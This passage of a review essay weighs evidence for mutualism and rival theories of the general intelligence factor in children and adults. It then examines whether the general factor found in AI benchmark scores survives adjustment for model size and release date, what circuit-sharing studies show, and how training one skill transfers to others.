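Researchers have therefore looked at how scores change. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested vocabulary and matrix reasoning in 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. They compared three models of the changes. In one, a general ability drove both scores. In another, reasoning helped vocabulary but vocabulary did not help reasoning, as the psychologist Raymond Cattell's investment theory predicts. In the third, the mutualism model, each ability helped the other.

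The mutualism model fitted almost perfectly, with an RMSEA of 0.00 compared with 0.107 for the general-ability model and 0.099 for the investment model. It was about 20 million times more likely than the other two to be the best of the three, according to an index that penalises complexity. The effects were small. Initial vocabulary accounted for 4.1% of the differences in reasoning gains, and initial reasoning for 2.1% of the differences in vocabulary gains.

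Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* that regression to the mean could have produced this result. Kievit and colleagues had adjusted for each person's initial score on the ability that was changing, which in effect compares people with the same initial score. If two people have the same reasoning score but one has a much larger vocabulary, that person is probably the better reasoner and scored below their usual level, because the two abilities correlate. Their reasoning score will tend to rise at the next test even if vocabulary does not help reasoning grow.

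In simulations where nobody's ability changed, the same method regularly produced such effects. When Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed the real data without the adjustment, the effect of vocabulary on reasoning gains fell from 0.203 to −0.022. They also ran the analysis backwards in time, which should reverse the sign of a real effect. The effects stayed positive, though they were small and not statistically significant.

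The criticism is serious, but it does not disprove that abilities help one another. In the mutualism equation, an ability's growth depends on its own level as well as on the other abilities, which is a good theoretical reason to adjust for that level. But the adjusted result can appear with or without mutual help, so it is much weaker evidence than the figure of 20 million suggests.

A replication in younger children has the same weakness. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, tested 227 children three times between ages 6 and 8. The effects were stronger than in the older group, as the earlier paper had predicted. The effect of vocabulary on reasoning gains was 0.33 in the first interval and 0.45 in the second, compared with 0.20 in the older group. The effect of reasoning on vocabulary gains was also larger, but not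 significantly.

Kievit and colleagues also simulated 1,000 datasets in which a growing general ability caused the scores, and their method correctly selected the general-ability model in 999. This makes it less likely that a growing general ability explains their results, but it does not rule out Sorjonen and colleagues' explanation, in which abilities are stable and correlated but scores fluctuate temporarily. The replication did allow for measurement error, but it used the tests' internal consistency, which does not show whether a child scored lower than usual because of a bad day.

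The same dispute recurred in 2026. Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that fluid intelligence and associative learning, the ability to form connections between pieces of information, strengthen each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin could not obtain the data, so for *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026) they simulated scores with the same correlations. When they fitted the type of model Ren used, learning had a positive effect on later intelligence (0.29), but the reverse effect was not significant. The effects were also positive when they reversed the time order in the models, although real effects should have turned negative. A model in which neither ability influenced the other fitted very well.

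Experiments that train one ability would avoid many of these problems, but the expected effects are small. In the paper's main case, a lasting improvement of 0.6 standard deviations in one ability would raise each of the others by only 0.1. A simple comparison of trained and untrained groups would need roughly 1,600 people in each to detect that increase reliably. Training that raised a score without changing the resource would have no permanent effect, because the abilities would return to the same steady state. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, note that learning one skill often helps only related skills, and only weakly. Their model needs only weak links, so disappointing training results neither refute nor support it.

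### Does the general factor strengthen with age?

If abilities begin uncorrelated, the general factor should be weak in early childhood and grow stronger. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested this prediction in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor strengthened slightly until about age 10, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests given at different ages. He concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but warned of important limitations.

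The correlations might already have formed by age 2.5. Van der Maas and colleagues cited a study of infants aged 7 and 12 months, whose scores on different tests correlated much less than those of older children. Their 2006 paper also included a simulation in which the general factor formed very early and then stayed stable. But that simulation used links of 0.065, and the steady-state formula shows that abilities would then correlate at 0.99, far more than real ones do. With links of 0.05, the correlations were realistic, but the factor kept strengthening through most of development. Gignac's result therefore counts against the simple model, because neither setting gives both the right correlations and the right timing.

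### Network models of test scores

Other researchers have compared how well networks and factors describe scores from a single age. In a psychometric network, which has no factors, two tests are linked if they still correlate after the analysis accounts for all the other tests. Kan and colleagues fitted such networks to three datasets, including one from 1,800 people who had taken all 15 subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test. The networks fitted all three datasets better than the established g models did.

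A network has an advantage in such comparisons because researchers often choose its links by looking at the data. Kan, de Jonge and colleagues (2020), in *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models*, addressed this by fitting a network derived from the American version of the Wechsler test to scores from the Hungarian version. It still fitted well, and better than the g model. The following year, *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling* found that both kinds of model generally fitted the Wechsler data acceptably. It did not choose between them because its networks were exploratory and its factor models confirmatory.

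Even if network models clearly outperformed their rivals, that would be little evidence for mutualism. A link shows that two tests share something the other tests do not capture, but not that one ability helped the other grow. Overlapping processes could produce the same link just as well. *Extending psychometric network analysis* itself allows that common influences, such as genetic ones, may be present too.

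### Networks that grow

The least realistic part of the 2006 model is probably its fixed table of links, which is the same for everyone. *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026) found that the interactions between children's mental processes changed across development and were more general at some ages than at others. It concluded that mutualism would need links that vary with age and from person to person.

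*Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) describes a successor called wired intelligence, which gives each person a separate network. Its nodes are particular facts and procedures, such as addition problems, and each is either mastered or not. Only nodes in the same state can be connected. A child who learns a method for adding connects the problems it solves, while a systematic mistake can connect problems the child gets wrong. The model mathematically guarantees a positive manifold across people and also reproduces a widening gap between stronger and weaker learners.

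The model's current equations describe only a finished network, although its name suggests growth. Adding and removing nodes as a child learns could mean that positive correlations are no longer guaranteed, and Savi and colleagues write that the available remedies all have limitations.

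## What a general factor in AI benchmark scores shows

AI benchmark scores also show a positive manifold, as models that do well on one benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing them, tend to do well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026 for 12 benchmarks, including tests of scientific knowledge, coding, instruction following and paid professional work. All 12 scores were available for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average.

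Zhu's first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, which is the variance the benchmarks share. The usual human figure of 40 to 60% is a share of total variance, so the two are not comparable. The first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible, is a better comparison. It accounted for 79.4% of the total variance.

The 74.5% is only a rough guide to the size of the general factor. The standard checks found one factor, but a single factor would account for all of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three and reported the share of the first. That first factor may not be the general one, because a general factor should predict scores about as well as a plain average of the benchmarks does. On a professional-work benchmark left out of the analysis, the first factor alone accounted for 11% of the variance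 in scores, whereas the average of the other 11 benchmarks accounted for 77%.

Earlier studies had found the same pattern. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models in a public repository, leaving 591. The models' scores on 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They warned that their tests covered a narrower range than a good human battery, which could inflate the figure.

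Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, instead found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Han Hao and co-author Andrew Conway also work on process overlap theory. Finding three factors doesn't rule out a general factor, since human test batteries have group factors as well as g. The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. As Zhu notes, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used a more lenient rule and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied a stricter rule to 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance.

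The AI factor may still differ in content from the human one. Matrix puzzles measure g well in people, but when Haznitrama and colleagues gave them to ten AI models as images, the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, the true correlation could lie between about −0.57 and 0.68. But the models did better on a text version of the puzzles, which people found harder than the image version. A factor derived mostly from text benchmarks may therefore be a poor measure of visual reasoning.

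### Newer and larger models

Developers build each generation of models to improve on the last at nearly everything. This alone could produce a general factor. Similarly, in a group of children aged 4 to 16, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary because both increase with age.

The theories of human intelligence were not written about AI, so their predictions about benchmark scores are inferences. All of them imply that scores should still correlate among models of the same age and size. Such models might differ in a general ability, in components that several benchmarks share, or in particular resources whose benefits spread to other abilities. If no correlation remained, these theories would have nothing to explain.

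Zhu tested this by removing the part of each benchmark score that a model's release date predicts, then repeating the factor analysis. After this date adjustment, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are consistent with no change. The estimated drop also varied with the sample, rising to 24.1 points when Zhu kept one configuration per model. Among 58 models with known training compute, it was 16.5 points after adjusting for date but only 9.3 after adjusting for both date and compute.

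*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adjusted for size instead, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 reasoning tasks. Size means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adjusted for date in 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
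|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | Number of parameters | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | 19 | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |

A general factor remained in each case. Even the lowest result, Kearns's average correlation of 0.48, is about as high as the correlations psychologists find between human tests.

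Kearns nevertheless concludes that the dominant factor is a proxy for size. His main evidence is that one factor held 72% of the common variance in an ordinary analysis, whereas the three largest factors held 41%, 36% and 14% in an analysis that included size. But he also transformed the scores in the second analysis, to allow for their levelling off near the top and bottom of each test. When he transformed the scores and left size out, the three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

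Model size clearly matters, though. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it correlated with the general factor at between 0.54 and 0.62, so it accounts for roughly 30 to 40% of the differences between models on that factor. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and separated a general factor from factors specific to each of six benchmarks. Larger models scored much higher on the general factor but hardly differed from smaller ones on most of the specific factors. The main exception was the factor for a test of broad knowledge, on which larger models also scored higher.

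In the mutualism model's terms, an AI model's size looks like a common cause that raises every resource at once. But size is not itself a general ability of the AI model, just as a school's budget is not an ability of its pupils.

Other common causes could explain what remains after these adjustments. A developer with better training data or more skilled engineers may improve every score. Most models learn from much the same internet text, and many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals. Adjusting for date can also remove too much, because newer models may really be more capable in general. The adjusted figures show how models released at about the same time differ, which helps in choosing between them, but they cannot separate a general ability from these other causes.

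### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest around 2023 and has since weakened as developers took different approaches, such as training models to reason at length or use tools. On five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released over the following six months. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 64% among the most recent models.

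These samples are far too small to show a decline. The first two groups contain seven models each. Shares of 92% and 77% correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71, and for any one pair of benchmarks, a difference of that size between two groups of seven is less than one standard error. The last group contains only four models. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average by chance, so we can infer almost nothing from the observed 64%. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot confirm a second factor in this group, but he treats the earlier fall from 92% to 77% as real.

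Even if the fall is real, rising scores could explain it more simply. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods. As models approach the maximum score, the differences between them shrink and errors in the tests matter more, which lowers the correlations. Zhu's newer data, mostly from harder benchmarks, show no sign of a collapse.

Krakauer also reports that models trade one ability against another. After he removed the first component from scores on the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden.

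But the arithmetic forces the average to be negative. Suppose all five benchmarks load equally on the first component. Removing it then amounts to subtracting a model's average standardised score from each of its five scores, so the five remainders must add up to zero. A sum that is always zero has no variance. If v is the variance of each remainder and c is the average covariance between two of them, then:

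5v + 20c = 0, so c = −v/4

The average correlation must therefore be −0.25. Krakauer's loadings are nearly equal, at 0.44 to 0.46, and his average correlation is almost exactly −0.25. Five benchmarks that measured one ability plus random error would give the same result.

The pairs that stay positive are more informative. After the removal, competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53, which suggests group factors. However, the remainders contain only a tenth of the original variance. School arithmetic and graduate-level science were the most negative pair, at −0.80, but their scores correlated at 0.47 after adjusting for release date. Models that were unusually good at one for their release date tended to be good at the other too, so there was no overall trade-off between them.

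### Do benchmarks draw on the same components?

Researchers can test sampling theories more directly in AI models than in people, because they can switch off parts of a model and see which tasks it does worse on. If we apply Thomson's bond model to Zhu's benchmarks, and assume that each benchmark uses the same share of the bonds, an average correlation of 0.79 means that this share is 79%. About 6% of the bonds would then serve all 12 benchmarks. Process overlap theory suggests that some components are general-purpose and others serve one domain. A general ability might appear as a single set of components that every task uses in much the same way, whereas mutualism does not require tasks to share components. These predictions are all inferred from theories about people.

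In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for shared components in five language models. Their six tasks included addition, logic, school science questions and finding information in a passage. For each task, they estimated how much each component contributed to the model's answers on 1,000 examples. They then switched off the components that were among the most important in at least half of the examples and measured how far accuracy fell.

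They did this first for large parts: attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process it at each position. The tasks shared most of their important parts. With one method of choosing these parts, switching off a task's own set reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's set. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. In one model, the few attention heads that all the tasks shared had general-purpose roles.

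The results for individual neurons were very different. Only closely related tasks shared many important neurons, and switching off a task's own neurons hurt performance on it far more than switching off another task's. The two results are compatible because each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons.

Other studies also find that sharing is selective. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) examined four tasks in models that process both images and text. The important neurons that tasks shared were concentrated in a few combinations of tasks, and no large set served all four tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, shared many attention heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. It also notes that a shared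 head may produce different outputs in different tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the effect of a shared head can change with the task.

This pattern fits Thomson's later clusters of bonds, or process overlap theory, better than it fits bonds drawn at random or a single mechanism that does the same job everywhere. But the result depends heavily on the method. Li and Subramani's two methods identified quite different parts for the same task, and those parts overlapped less than the parts that one of the methods identified for different tasks.

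A more basic gap is that these studies describe the inside of one model at a time, whereas benchmark correlations describe differences between models. Two tasks could share every component within each model and still not correlate across models, if those components worked equally well in all of them. To test a sampling theory, researchers would need to measure the overlap between many pairs of tasks and check whether pairs with more overlap correlate more strongly across models, which none of these studies did.

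### Does training one skill improve others?

Unlike correlations, training experiments can show causation. Training that improved a general ability would presumably raise all benchmark scores, roughly in proportion to their loadings on the general factor. Under a sampling theory, only tasks that use the strengthened components should improve, whereas under mutualism the gains could spread further.

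Some skills clearly do transfer. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) further trained a model with 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles and no mathematics. The share of hard olympiad-style mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. It had already learned from general text, so the puzzles may have made it better at using mathematics it knew. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found narrower transfer, between tasks of the same kind. Training on some algebra tasks raised scores on others by 11.7%, and the corresponding gain in arithmetic was 6.3%.

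Whether training on one subject improves a model's performance on others also depends on how the model learns. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) trained two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems. One learned by imitating worked solutions, and the other by reinforcement, in which the model tries its own solutions and training strengthens those that reach the right answer. The reinforcement-trained copy became better at mathematics and scored 17.1 points higher than the other on a coding benchmark, but only 1.8 points higher on graduate-level science. It also improved on tasks that need little reasoning, whereas models that learned by imitation often got worse at these.

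Training on one subject can also help another more than the reverse. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small model separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training on any of the four improved its mathematics, and science gained somewhat from the other subjects. Logic and puzzle scores hardly improved unless the training included those subjects. This is hard to explain if training raises a single general ability, because logic and puzzle scores should then have risen too. It also counts against a simple bond model in which tasks draw their bonds at random. Training on mathematics would then strengthen about the same proportion of the bonds behind every other task, so logic should gain about as much as science. Domain-specific components would explain the difference better, but so would the model having already seen a lot of mathematics and needing little help to use it.

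Improving one skill may even harm another. In Hardy and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions scored higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark and lower on the factor specific to a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off, but the evidence is only correlational, and the negative association varied a good deal between analyses. Mutualism allows for some harmful links of this kind.

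*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* tried to infer such links from the benchmark scores of more than 1,500 models, after accounting for which original model each came from. It found a chain in which general problem-solving influences instruction following, which influences mathematics. This chain looks more like Cattell's investment theory than mutualism, because the influence runs in one direction. The inference also relies on assumptions about the data that a training experiment would not need.

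In October, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) described the question of how far training transfers as "actively debated". Even wide transfer would not establish mutualism, because most of these experiments test the other skills as soon as training on the first one ends, and an immediate gain could come from components that both skills use. Mutualism implies that a model which is better at mathematics should learn more from later training in science. A direct test would train one of two copies of a model on mathematics, then give both the same science training and compare how much each improved in science.
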